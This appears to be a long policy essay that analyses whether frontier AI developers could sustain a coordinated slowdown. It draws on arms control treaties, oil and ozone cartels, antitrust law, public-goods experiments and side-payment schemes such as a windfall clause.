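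The United States gave up little that it wanted. President Nixon had already ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. According to Larsen and Wirtz, the United States decided that keeping these weapons would not make it safer even if other states still had them. Its payoff from holding back while others defected (S) was at least as good as its payoff from mutual defection (P), so it had no reason to defect whatever anyone else did.

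The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

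Cheating offered the Soviet leadership a weapon that its main rivals had given up. The leadership could not deter anyone with a weapon it denied having, and using it against the United States would have invited nuclear retaliation. The gain was modest for a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. But the programme was fairly easy to hide, because no inspector could visit the laboratories and a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant. Even a small gain can lead a state to cheat when it is unlikely to face consequences.

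Opponents of an AI pause cite this breach as a warning, and they have a point about cheating. But the convention survived. The United States did not resume making biological weapons when it learned what the Soviet Union had done, because it had never thought it needed them for its security. A secret AI programme would be much more dangerous to an agreement if it gave as large an advantage as Aschenbrenner expects.

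### Where the comparison fails

Arms control usually saves its members money. The preamble to the Washington treaty gives reducing the "burdens of competition in armament" as one of its purposes. In 1919 Admiral Jellicoe, a former head of the British navy, estimated that the Pacific fleet he recommended would cost £14 million a year to run. Jervis notes that states find it easier to cooperate when they have pressing uses for the money at home, because that raises the opportunity cost of arms. Unlike a navy, whose opportunity cost lies mostly in building, an AI developer incurs much of its opportunity cost by not building, since a better model brings in customers.

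The example with two players shows how much this matters. As before, each player starts with 20, and a player that defects alone takes 15 from its rival. Suppose that the weapon costs 5 to build and earns nothing, while the AI system adds 20. If there is no risk of disaster, the payoffs are:

| | Weapon that costs 5 | AI system that earns 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 20 | 20 |
| Player builds alone (T) | 30 | 55 |
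| Player holds back alone (S) | 5 | 5 |
| Both build (P) | 15 | 40 |

The weapon creates a prisoner's dilemma. Even if it could never cause a disaster, both players would rather hold back together than build together, because building costs each of them 5 and their gains in relative power cancel out. The AI system creates a deadlock, because its revenue doesn't cancel out when both sides build. The players have no common interest in holding back unless building it carries a risk above 50% of losing everything. At a risk of 40%, the weapon game is a stag hunt, but the AI game is still a deadlock. AI restraint therefore depends on a shared belief that the danger is large, which navies did not need in order to agree on fewer battleships.

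The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Weapons support industries too, and in 1921 Admiral Beatty, the head of the British navy, thought that a halt to battleship building would cripple Britain's shipyards. AI is also expensive to develop. Amazon alone invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, according to *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, so developers that paused could save some of what they now spend. They could also keep selling their existing models. Gan assumes that a lab at full speed uses half of its computing power to develop stronger models and 5% for safety research, which leaves 45% for serving customers. A lab that stopped developing stronger models could use much of the freed half to serve more customers. It would lose the income from better models it never trained, but that income is uncertain.

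The naval negotiators of 1921 left aircraft alone, the one technology they faced that also had commercial value. Hughes's plan set no limit on the number of naval aircraft, on the ground that commercial aircraft were easy to adapt for war. The treaty limited only the carriers, and aircraft later did more than battleships to decide the Pacific war. An AI agreement that spared whatever was commercially valuable might also leave out most of what mattered.

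Battleships were also easy to count. Members of the Washington treaty had to tell one another the displacement, main dimensions and keel-laying date of each replacement ship. Some of a ship's fighting power was internal, so the treaty restricted how far a navy could rebuild an old ship. It allowed up to 3,000 tons of extra protection against air and submarine attack, but almost no changes to armour or main guns. AI has no obvious equivalent. A developer can make a model more capable by training it further or improving the software around it, then use the result inside the company without releasing it, so outsiders may see no change.

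Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and few everyday uses, but military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspecting one would mean intruding on the other. They would prefer an "AI cartel" of states and companies that makes military systems recognisable. Vaynman and Andrew Coe, in earlier work that Gan cites, think arms control of any kind is rare because inspection that would reassure a rival may also reveal secrets.

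AI restraint also differs from arms control in the risk of accidents, and this difference favours restraint. A battleship is mainly a danger to the people it is aimed at. Many of those who want to hold back AI fear that a system will fail badly or escape control, which could harm its developer as much as anyone. A state that broke the Washington treaty would simply have had an extra battleship, but a developer that breaks a pause takes on part of the risk the pause was meant to prevent, which lowers the temptation payoff.

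The risk of harming themselves may not be enough to make states or companies hold back. The leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, yet the bioweapons programme carried on for another decade. Its managers may have thought they could avoid the next accident, and an AI developer that believes itself more careful than its rivals could reason the same way. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that commercial rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety, even though the products that fail are their own.

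## What AI restraint shares with output quotas

An AI developer that holds back gives up something it could sell, unlike navies that agreed to build fewer battleships, which saved money. Oil producers also give up sales when they agree on production quotas. A quota caps what each member of a group may sell, so a member that keeps to it turns away paying customers. Economists call such a group a cartel. Because its members sell less, the price rises and all of them can earn more than they would by competing, so restraint can be profitable even if nobody faces any danger.

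### A cartel of two producers

In the standard textbook example, two producers sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 120 minus the total number of units they sell. A producer that sells more therefore lowers the price of every unit, including its rival's.

| | Output | Price | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the quota | 30 each | 60 | 1,800 each |
| One cheats | 45 for the cheat, 30 for the other | 45 | 2,025 for the cheat, 1,350 for the other |
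| Open competition | 40 each | 40 | 1,600 each |

The pair earns most by selling 60 units in all, so each takes a quota of 30. If one keeps to 30, the other earns most by selling 45. Without an agreement, each sells 40, because that is the most profitable response to a rival selling 40. The earnings are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement would fail if the two chose their output only once.

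Producers usually meet repeatedly, so they can threaten to punish cheating. Suppose each keeps to 30 as long as the other does, and switches permanently to open competition if the other cheats. Cheating then brings in an extra 225 once and costs 200 in every later period. Whether cheating is worth it depends on the producer's patience, which economists measure with a discount factor, δ, the value today of 1 due next period. A producer with a δ of 0.9 would accept 90 now instead of 100 next period. The future losses are worth 200δ/(1 − δ) today, which outweighs the gain of 225 if δ is above 225/425, or about 0.53.

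Slow detection and a larger membership both make cheating harder to deter. If cheating can go unnoticed for two periods, δ has to be at least 0.73 to deter it. With ten equal producers instead of two, δ has to be at least 0.75 even if the others notice cheating at once, because each member gets a small share of the joint profit and can take customers from nine others. A handful of companies are at the frontier of AI, which is a fairly good number for sustaining a cartel.

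### Oil quotas and the ozone treaty

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set production quotas since 1982. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found in 2014 that its members had exceeded them 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009, by about 10% on average. He doubted that OPEC did much to limit output, and thought its members valued it largely for the political standing it gave them.

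Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, has sometimes carried out the threat in the example. In the early 1980s it cut its own output while others cheated, then gave up and raised production, and by 1986 the oil price had fallen by more than half. In March 2020 it flooded the market again after Russia refused to cut further. Within weeks the two countries and their partners agreed to a record cut of 9.7 million barrels a day, although the collapse in demand during the pandemic also pushed them to settle.

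Cheating has continued since. In March 2025 Kazakhstan, which joined the agreement as a partner of OPEC, produced about 1.85 million barrels a day against a quota of about 1.47 million. Foreign companies had just finished an expensive expansion of the country's largest field, and the energy minister said he could not make them cut back. An AI developer that had just paid for a data centre would be in much the same position as those companies.

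The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has held far better than OPEC's quotas. It limited the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, and later amendments phased them out. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and together they have cut their use of the substances the treaty first covered by about 99%. The treaty had advantages that OPEC lacks. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, so they gave up much less than the whole value of their CFC business. The treaty also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

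Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. The scientists could detect the cheating because the gas collects in the air, where anyone can measure it, whereas a secretly trained AI model leaves no such trace.

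A developer that halts its most advanced work has no obvious substitute to sell, though it can keep improving products built on its existing models. The ozone treaty's trade measures are easier to copy. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development and strictly limiting chip exports to companies and countries that do not agree to put safety first, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). Such limits would penalize those that refuse, as the ozone treaty did.

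### How a slowdown could pay the developers

Some critics think that AI companies have a cartel's reasons for wanting to slow down. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), the writer and activist Cory Doctorow argues that customers can switch chatbots easily, so each new model takes customers from its rivals. A company must therefore start paying for its next model before it has earned back what it spent on the last one. He says the companies would all be better off if they stopped together, but an open agreement to do so would be illegal, and Chinese developers would catch up. He thinks they have found a way around both obstacles by telling the government that superintelligence could kill everyone. The government might then permit the agreement and ban the Chinese models.

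The technology site Tom's Hardware put the combined capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $410 billion in 2025 and expected about $725 billion in 2026. Some of that spending is not for AI, and some serves customers of existing models, but companies that agreed to train new models more slowly could put off part of the rest. EconoTimes says that a slowdown might also delay stricter laws, and that costly safety standards could keep smaller competitors out.

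Whether joint restraint raises profits in this way depends on how new models affect the market as a whole. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose profits rise with their own capability, at a rate α, and fall with their rival's, at a rate β. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, a company that advances alone by one unit earns about 35% more, and its rival earns about 18% less. If both advance by one unit, both earn about 11% more, so a joint pause costs them money unless it averts a disaster. If β were 0.4 instead, joint progress would leave each about 10% worse off, and both would prefer a joint pause even if AI were perfectly safe.

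Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, and they leave out the cost of development. Doctorow believes roughly the opposite on both points. Investors seem to side with Fudenberg and Koh, since they would hardly pay so much for chips if they thought better models would only move customers from one company to another. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has spoken of a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic could not reach most of that market with the models it sells now. But investors can be wrong, and a company may want a growing market and still be short of cash this year.

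A cartel's members can also lose money if a producer stays outside it. If the example had a third producer and all three competed, each would sell 30 at a price of 30 and earn 900. If two of them then agreed to maximise their joint earnings while the third responded as it liked, the pair would cut back to 20 each, the outsider would expand to 40, and the price would rise to 40. The outsider would earn 1,600, while each member of the pair would earn 800, less than before the agreement. American companies that slowed down alone could lose out in the same way to Chinese developers, who in Doctorow's account are only four months behind. He is therefore right that a profitable slowdown would need a way to keep Chinese models out.

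### The charge that incumbents are protecting themselves

Critics were making a similar charge before Amodei published his proposal. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen said that large AI companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" (Fortune, 2023). In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), his business partner Ben Horowitz discussed what would happen if a few laboratories came to dominate AI. Fudenberg and Koh cite Horowitz alongside Doctorow as a critic who fears that government intervention would protect the leading firms. But Horowitz was speaking about restrictions on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and he did so in July 2026, before Amodei's proposal came out in September. Both investors have interests of their own, because they back young companies that would have to compete with the leaders.

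After the September proposals, people with little else in common began to argue that a slowdown would help the leading AI companies. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, accepts that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A leader that persuades everyone to slow down at once keeps its lead. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the leading laboratories may be sincere but that a slower pace would also be useful to them. When AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law, the Trump administration accused them of "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

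Some of the support for a slowdown came from people other than chief executives. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to help develop ways to pace AI. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that so much agreement among bitter rivals was a warning worth heeding. Their agreement is weaker evidence than he thinks, since rivals in a cartel also agree, and many AI company employees own shares in their companies. Still, the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down at that point, so they stood to gain little right away.

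The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a blunter objection to the statement from the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who said that the companies could simply stop. That overlooks the sucker's payoff, the loss to a company that stops while its rivals continue. To avoid that loss, a company may refuse to stop alone and still sincerely wish that everyone would stop.

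The charge also fits badly with the argument that no company can resist racing. If Doctorow is right that the companies would earn more by slowing down together, they have a common interest in restraint, and an agreement among them is easier to reach than pessimists think. It would still need policing, because each member of a cartel gains by cheating. A company that would profit from a slowdown may also be right about the danger, but its gain is a reason to look for evidence from people who would not profit.

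The "AI cartel" that Vaynman and Volpe propose in the collection by Kreps and colleagues would deliberately use private gain to encourage cooperation. Its members would have to mark their military AI, for example with watermarks or distinct hardware, rather than limit output as the name suggests. Companies that joined could charge governments higher prices, keep their access to lucrative markets and get public help with the cost of complying. The scheme works more like the ozone treaty's trade rules than like an oil quota. However, it would do little about a dangerous system that its developer had labelled correctly.

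### What competition law says

American companies that agreed to slow down would run into the law against cartels. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they normally treat an agreement to fix prices or limit output as illegal per se, whatever its justification. The legal scholar Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might put a formal pause in that category, because in form it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

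The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to punish. The Supreme Court has said that companies do not break the law merely by watching one another's prices and following suit, and the same may be true of pauses. The risk is higher if they all sign contracts with one auditor who can trigger a pause, and highest if they agree directly with one another. Features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, and penalties for defection, would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

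The companies also cannot rely on a safety defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding was needed because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to this defence for AI, whose worst risks fall on people who never bought anything. A company's lawyers would still have to worry about years of litigation and triple damages. A lawsuit in September 2026 already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

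Most of the competition experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but would welcome guidance from the authorities. The Justice Department can already give companies a written opinion on a plan before they carry it out. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that stifle competition. Another thought that the authorities had neither the mandate nor the expertise to trade competition off against safety.

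A law that set when every developer must stop would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. It would also bind newcomers, which a private agreement cannot do. Governments would have to negotiate a slowdown involving China anyway, and American courts have declined to apply the Sherman Act to OPEC, whose members are states.

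### Where the comparison fails

Restraint benefits a cartel's members even when it averts no danger. They earn 1,800 each instead of 1,600 because their customers pay more. Under open competition, the customers in the example buy 80 units at a price of 40. Their total gain, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, is 3,200. Under the quota they buy 60 units at 60, and their gain falls to 1,800. The two producers together are 400 better off and their customers are 1,400 worse off, which is why the law forbids such agreements.

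Customers also lose something under AI restraint, since they would wait longer for better models. But restraint may protect them, along with people who never use AI, from a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost these people 14,000 and restraint would cost them 1,400, as the quota does. They would be better off if restraint cut the risk of disaster by more than ten percentage points. A court that looks only at competition would count the 1,400 but not the reduced risk.

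Private companies are therefore likely to err in opposite directions in the two cases. A cartel holds back more than is good for the public, because it ignores its customers' losses. AI developers who care mainly about profit would hold back too little, because they ignore most of the harm a disaster would do to others. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs companies only their future profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also took the public's losses into account.

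Cheating also has a longer effect in AI, because a developer that breaks a pause keeps the lead it has gained. An oil producer that breaks its quota sells some extra barrels, but is back on equal terms with the others once they respond. In the quota example, suppose a lasting lead let the cheat earn 1,750 a period under open competition instead of 1,600. It would then lose only 50 a period once the others responded, and the discount factor needed to deter it would rise from 0.53 to 0.82. If the lead let it earn 1,800 or more a period, the threat of open competition would not deter cheating.

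A government can keep a limit on production while removing the private gain from it. When the United States carried out the ozone treaty, it gave the rights to produce CFCs to the existing manufacturers, who stood to make a windfall as the chemicals became scarce. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover that money. It could also tax the extra profits that AI developers made during a slowdown. Companies that supported the slowdown only for the money would then have less reason to do so, but those that feared a disaster would still want it.

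## The argument that a forgone gain is a cost like any other

Navies, oil producers and AI developers all cooperate by holding back. They differ in how much they give up and how much each could gain by cheating, and both amounts would matter just as much if they cooperated by paying. Standard economics treats a pound not earned as equal to a pound paid, so for any game about holding back, one can write a game about paying with the same payoffs. If people respond only to payoffs, we can learn a good deal about AI restraint from experiments in which people pay into a common fund, as long as the experimenters set the right amounts.

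### Turning one game into the other

A forgone gain can be rewritten as a cost with one line of algebra. *Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2022) does this for groups of four. In its giving game, each player starts with 20 tokens and pays some of them, c, into a common account. Each token in the account grows to 1.6 tokens, which the four players share equally, so a player ends up with 20 − c + 0.4C, where C is the group's total payment. In its taking game, the account starts with 80 tokens, the players start with none, and each can withdraw up to 20. A player who withdraws w ends up with w + 0.4(80 − W), where W is the group's total withdrawal.

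Leaving 5 tokens in the account has the same effect as paying in 5 out of 20, so w equals 20 − c and W equals 80 − C. Substituting these into the second formula gives the first. In both games, each player gets 32 if everyone cooperates fully and 20 if nobody does, while a lone defector gets 44.

The method still works when defectors harm other players. The economist James Andreoni showed this in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (Andreoni 1994), a working paper he published the following year. His players, in groups of five, divided 60 tokens between a private investment, which paid them one cent per token, and a group investment, which paid every member half a cent. He then described the same game differently. The group investment now paid only the investor, each token invested privately cost every other player half a cent, and everyone got 120 cents a round automatically. Those 120 cents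 equaled what each player would have received if the other four had put all their tokens into the group investment, so every combination of choices paid the same as before.

The two-player restraint game, in which developing adds 20 and a lone developer also takes 15 from its rival, can be turned into a payment in the same way. Let each player start with 40 instead of 20, and let cooperating mean paying 35, of which 15 goes to the other player. Before allowing for the risk of disaster, the results are:

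| | Restraint game | The same game as a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 20 | 40 − 35 + 15 = 20 |
| Player defects alone | 20 + 20 + 15 = 55 | 40 + 15 = 55 |
| Player cooperates alone | 20 − 15 = 5 | 40 − 35 = 5 |
| Both defect | 20 + 20 = 40 | 40 |

If the value of developing grows from 20 to 60, the matching payment game has each player start with 80 and pay 75. Restraint is harder to sustain in these examples because players must give up a larger share of what they have. The shares are 88% and 94%, compared with half in Milinski's original contribution game. An experimenter could run a payment game with these larger shares, and the results would bear on AI more closely than Milinski's.

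However, nearly half of the 35 goes to a rival, so it is not a payment into a common fund. Isaksen, Brekke and Richter (2019), in *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons*, point out that when one boat holds back in a shared fishery, the boats that fish the most benefit the most. A fund that pays everyone equally cannot reproduce that.

### Restraint as a public good

The climate games already use money to represent restraint. A country that cuts its emissions leaves coal in the ground, makes less steel or pays more for electricity, while Milinski's students handed over euros. Anyone who accepts this substitution for emissions cuts needs a reason to reject it for a decision not to train an AI model.

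Barrett, one of the economists behind those games, had already grouped restraint with other global public goods in *Why cooperate?* (2007), which sorts these goods by whose efforts they depend on. A single country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, whereas eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least. A separate chapter covers mutual restraint, which he describes as "agreeing what states ought not to do". Examples include not using or testing nuclear weapons.

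Barrett's classification supports the view that one theory covers both paying and holding back. It gives less support to using the climate as a model for AI, because he puts emissions cuts in a different category, goods that depend on everyone's combined efforts. One country can make up for another's emissions but not for another's nuclear test, and a dangerous AI system would be more like the test.

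### Experiments that change only the form

If payoffs were all that mattered, people would cooperate equally in two games with the same payoffs. Andreoni tested this with 80 students, half of whom played each version of his game for ten rounds, in new groups each time. Students who read that the group investment helped others put 34% of their tokens into it. Those who read that the private investment hurt others put 16% into the group investment, and 90% of them contributed nothing in the last round. A questionnaire suggested that all but one of the students understood which choices would earn them the most. Andreoni concluded that people enjoy doing a good deed more than they enjoy not doing a bad one.

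Andreoni changed only how he described the effects of a choice, whereas Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, changed what people had to do. Some participants gave tokens to an empty account and others refrained from taking tokens out of a full one, as in the two formulas above. When 288 people made the choice once, the final account held an average of 32.6 tokens out of 80 in the giving game and 23.8 in the taking game. When 160 others played 27 rounds in fixed groups, the averages were 16.9 and 10.6.

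Before these games, the researchers asked participants how much they would cooperate at each level of cooperation by the others. In the giving game, 64% would cooperate more if others did, and 17% would never cooperate. In the taking game, the shares were 42% and 28%. Gächter and colleagues suggest that contributing looks more generous than not taking, and so prompts more generosity in return. If that is right, an AI company that forgoes a gain by not training a model may get less credit from its rivals than one that pays the same amount into a fund.

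The difference has held up in later work, but the largest study found a small one. Gächter and colleagues repeated the single-choice test with 704 American online workers in their 2022 paper. Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions and weak* *social heuristics*, ran a similar game with 3,653 people and found gaps of four to seven percentage points. The table gives cooperation as a share of the most that players could have contributed or left alone:

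| Experiment | Players | Giving, or helping others | Not taking, or not harming others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni | 80 students, ten rounds | 34% | 16% |
| Gächter and colleagues, 2017 | 288 participants, one round | 41% | 30% |
| Gächter and colleagues, 2022 | 704 online workers, one round | 52% | 39% |
| Isler and colleagues | 672 people with no time limit, one round | 66% | 61% |

Other experiments comparing giving with taking have found the opposite effect or no difference. When the 2017 team simulated 1,000 experiments from the attitudes they had measured, cooperation was lower in the taking game in 70% of them. A single study can therefore easily miss the effect, even though it is real on average.

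In the second study by Isler and colleagues, people who had to answer within five seconds cooperated about seven points less when cooperating meant not taking than when it meant contributing. The gap was about one point among people who had to wait at least ten seconds. The first study, which had a looser time limit, found no such pattern, so the evidence is mixed. But boards and governments deliberate for far longer than ten seconds, so the gap may be small for their decisions.

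Threshold games are closer to the AI case, and their results disagree. In *Public good provision and public bad prevention* (Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman, 1998), groups of five needed three cooperators either to provide a public good or to prevent a public bad. According to *Impulse balance and framing effects in threshold public good games* (Cartwright, Stepanova and Xue, 2019), the two kinds of group did equally well at first, but the prevention groups did worse as the game went on. Cartwright and colleagues found a similar difference in Britain and China, which was large when the public good was worth little compared with the cost of cooperating and small when it was worth a lot.

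Their explanation assumes that people adjust towards whatever would have earned them more last time, and respond more strongly to reasons for acting than to reasons for not acting. Acting means contributing in a giving game and withdrawing in a taking game. If reasons for not acting count half as much, they calculate that a group in the giving version of the 1998 game can settle into a pattern in which each member contributes 65% of the time, while a group in the taking version always ends up with nobody cooperating. With AI, developing is the action, so the stronger response to reasons for acting would work against restraint.

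*Critical Mass in Collective Action* (Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu, 2023) found no consistent difference between giving and not taking among 297 students in Bangkok. Group size and the number of cooperators needed mattered much more. Students were about 32 percentage points more likely to contribute when success required everyone rather than half the group, and groups of three or five succeeded more often when everyone had to contribute. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where a few developers may all have to hold back.

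Isaksen and colleagues replicated Andreoni's result in his kind of game but found no effect in a game about a shared resource, which may help explain when wording matters. In the shared-resource game, the return on each token a player spent on harvesting equalled the number of tokens the whole group had held back, so a player could gain more by harvesting when the others held back more. The return was 80 when everyone followed their own interest and 140 when everyone did what was best for the group. AI has the same feature if a developer gains more by racing when its rivals have paused. In that case, describing restraint more favourably would probably do little to offset the incentive to race.

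The form of cooperation therefore seems to make a modest difference, usually one that counts against restraint. The difference is much smaller than the effect of not knowing the threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, and punishment may be able to offset it. In another experiment by the 2017 team, players could give up one unit to take three from another member of their group. They punished excessive taking more heavily than insufficient giving, and the average account ended up almost the same size, at 43.1 tokens in the taking game and 44.1 in the giving game. AI rivals could punish each other this way only if they knew who had broken an agreement.

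### Why a forgone gain might hurt less

The economist Richard Thaler argued in *Toward a Positive Theory of Consumer Choice* (1980) that people mind losing money they have more than failing to gain the same amount, so they underweight opportunity costs. One of his examples is a man who had bought wine for about $5 a bottle and later refused to sell it for $100 a bottle, although he had never paid more than $35 for one. Drinking a bottle cost him $100 in forgone income, which he would never have paid for one. Similarly, when shops charged card users more, credit card companies wanted them to call the difference a cash discount, because customers mind missing a discount less than paying a surcharge.

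By this reasoning, an AI company should find it easier to forgo $10 billion of future revenue than to pay out $10 billion. The payment would appear in its accounts, but the lost sales of a model it never trained would not. The temptation argument is about the size of the forgone gain, but Thaler's point is that people may give that gain less weight than its size deserves, which would make restraint easier.

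The giving and taking games test this idea directly, and the results go against it. Cooperating in the taking game means forgoing a gain, so people who underweight forgone gains should cooperate more there than in the giving game, but on average participants cooperated less. The students may not have felt that tokens they had received minutes earlier were theirs to lose. Thaler was also writing about private choices, where it does not matter whether others see a sacrifice as generous.

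His argument probably applies less to a company that has already planned its next system. People who confidently expect a gain can come to feel that it is already theirs, and investors set share prices based on expected gains. A developer that has leased data centres would also keep paying for them during a pause. Giving up a system would be easier before anyone had budgeted for it, which is a reason to agree on limits early.

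### Has paying proved easier in climate policy?

Governments have tried both paying and holding back to limit climate change. At a summit in Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer ones cut emissions and adapt to warming. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of whose members are rich countries, counted $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022, which means rich countries met the goal two years late.

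In Baku in November 2024, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources, roughly what developing countries had asked for. India's negotiator, Chandni Raina, called the agreement an "optical illusion".

Much of the dispute is about what counts. The OECD's totals include loans at their full value, although borrowers must repay them. Loans made up 69% of the public money in 2022 and grants 28%. The charity Oxfam counted only the grants and the benefit of lending below market rates, and estimated the true value for that year at $28–35 billion. In 2023 the news agency Reuters reported that governments had counted a coal plant in Bangladesh, a hotel expansion in Haiti and a chain of chocolate shops in Asia. Neither goal set how much each country should pay, so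 it was hard to say who had fallen short.

These disputes weaken one supposed advantage of paying, which is that contributions can be counted, as chips are in an experiment. Governments have argued for over a decade about how much is in this pot. Contributions can also stop suddenly. The United States promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund in 2014 and had paid $1 billion when President Trump halted payments in 2017. The Biden administration paid another $1 billion and pledged $3 billion more. In 2025 Trump cancelled the $4 billion still outstanding.

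Cutting emissions has hardly gone better overall, as global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached new records in 2023 and 2024. Some countries have still made substantial cuts, and by 2023 the European Union's net greenhouse gas emissions were 37% below their 1990 level. Comparing emissions cuts with payments is unfair either way, because the sums are so different. The $115.9 billion was about 0.2% of rich countries' annual income, far less than it would cost to replace their fossil fuels. Climate finance shows that governments will pay small amounts late, but not that they would pay an amount as large as the gain an AI developer might forgo.

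### Paying for restraint

If forgone gains and payments are interchangeable, someone can pay a developer to hold back. Economists call this a side payment. In the two-player example at a 60% risk of disaster, each player gets 20 if both hold back, and a player that breaks the agreement averages 22. If an outsider paid each player 3 for keeping the agreement, neither would gain by breaking it. Once the value of developing grows to 60, a player that breaks the agreement averages 38, so the payment would have to be more than 18, almost as much as each player owns. The money has to come from outside because two identical players who paid each other would end up where they started. The obvious source is the public, which would otherwise bear much of the harm from a disaster.

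Governments have paid for restraint before. In 1999 the fund set up under the ozone treaty agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories over ten years. Legal production ended on schedule, but illegal production of CFC-11 followed.

In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave the oil beneath part of the Yasuní rainforest in the ground if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half of what he expected the oil to earn. By 2013 Ecuador had received about $13 million, and Correa allowed drilling. In 2023, 59% of voters chose to stop the drilling without any payment.

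In 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two nuclear power stations. The deal collapsed at the end of 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. By then the power stations were years behind schedule. A party that sells its restraint can also threaten to resume whenever it wants better terms, so the buyer needs some way to withhold later payments.

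Another approach is to share the benefits of a technology with those that agree not to develop its dangerous forms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and most of them promise in return not to acquire nuclear weapons. A comparable agreement on AI could give countries cheap access to the leading models if they did not train their own. Shared technology can be misused, however. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Rivals could instead match each other's spending on safety research, which would turn part of an agreement on restraint into a payment.

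Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. Under it, AI companies would promise in advance to donate a large share of any extraordinary profits, meaning profits of about 1% of the world's output or more. Making the promise costs a company little, because such profits are unlikely.

O'Keefe's group mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI more widely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) used an early model to show that the clause might also make companies more careful. It built on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. That level is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins the race, but more safety makes it slower. Enmity measures how much a company minds a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).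 If the companies know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose that enmity is 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. It then chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% risk of disaster. Now let the winner donate part of its prize to causes that every company values at 80% of having the money itself. The formulas in the model give these results, on a scale where winning safely without a clause is worth 1:

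| | No clause | Winner gives 50% | Winner gives 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 25% | 45% | 100% |
| Average payoff to the leader | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Average payoff to the runner-up | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

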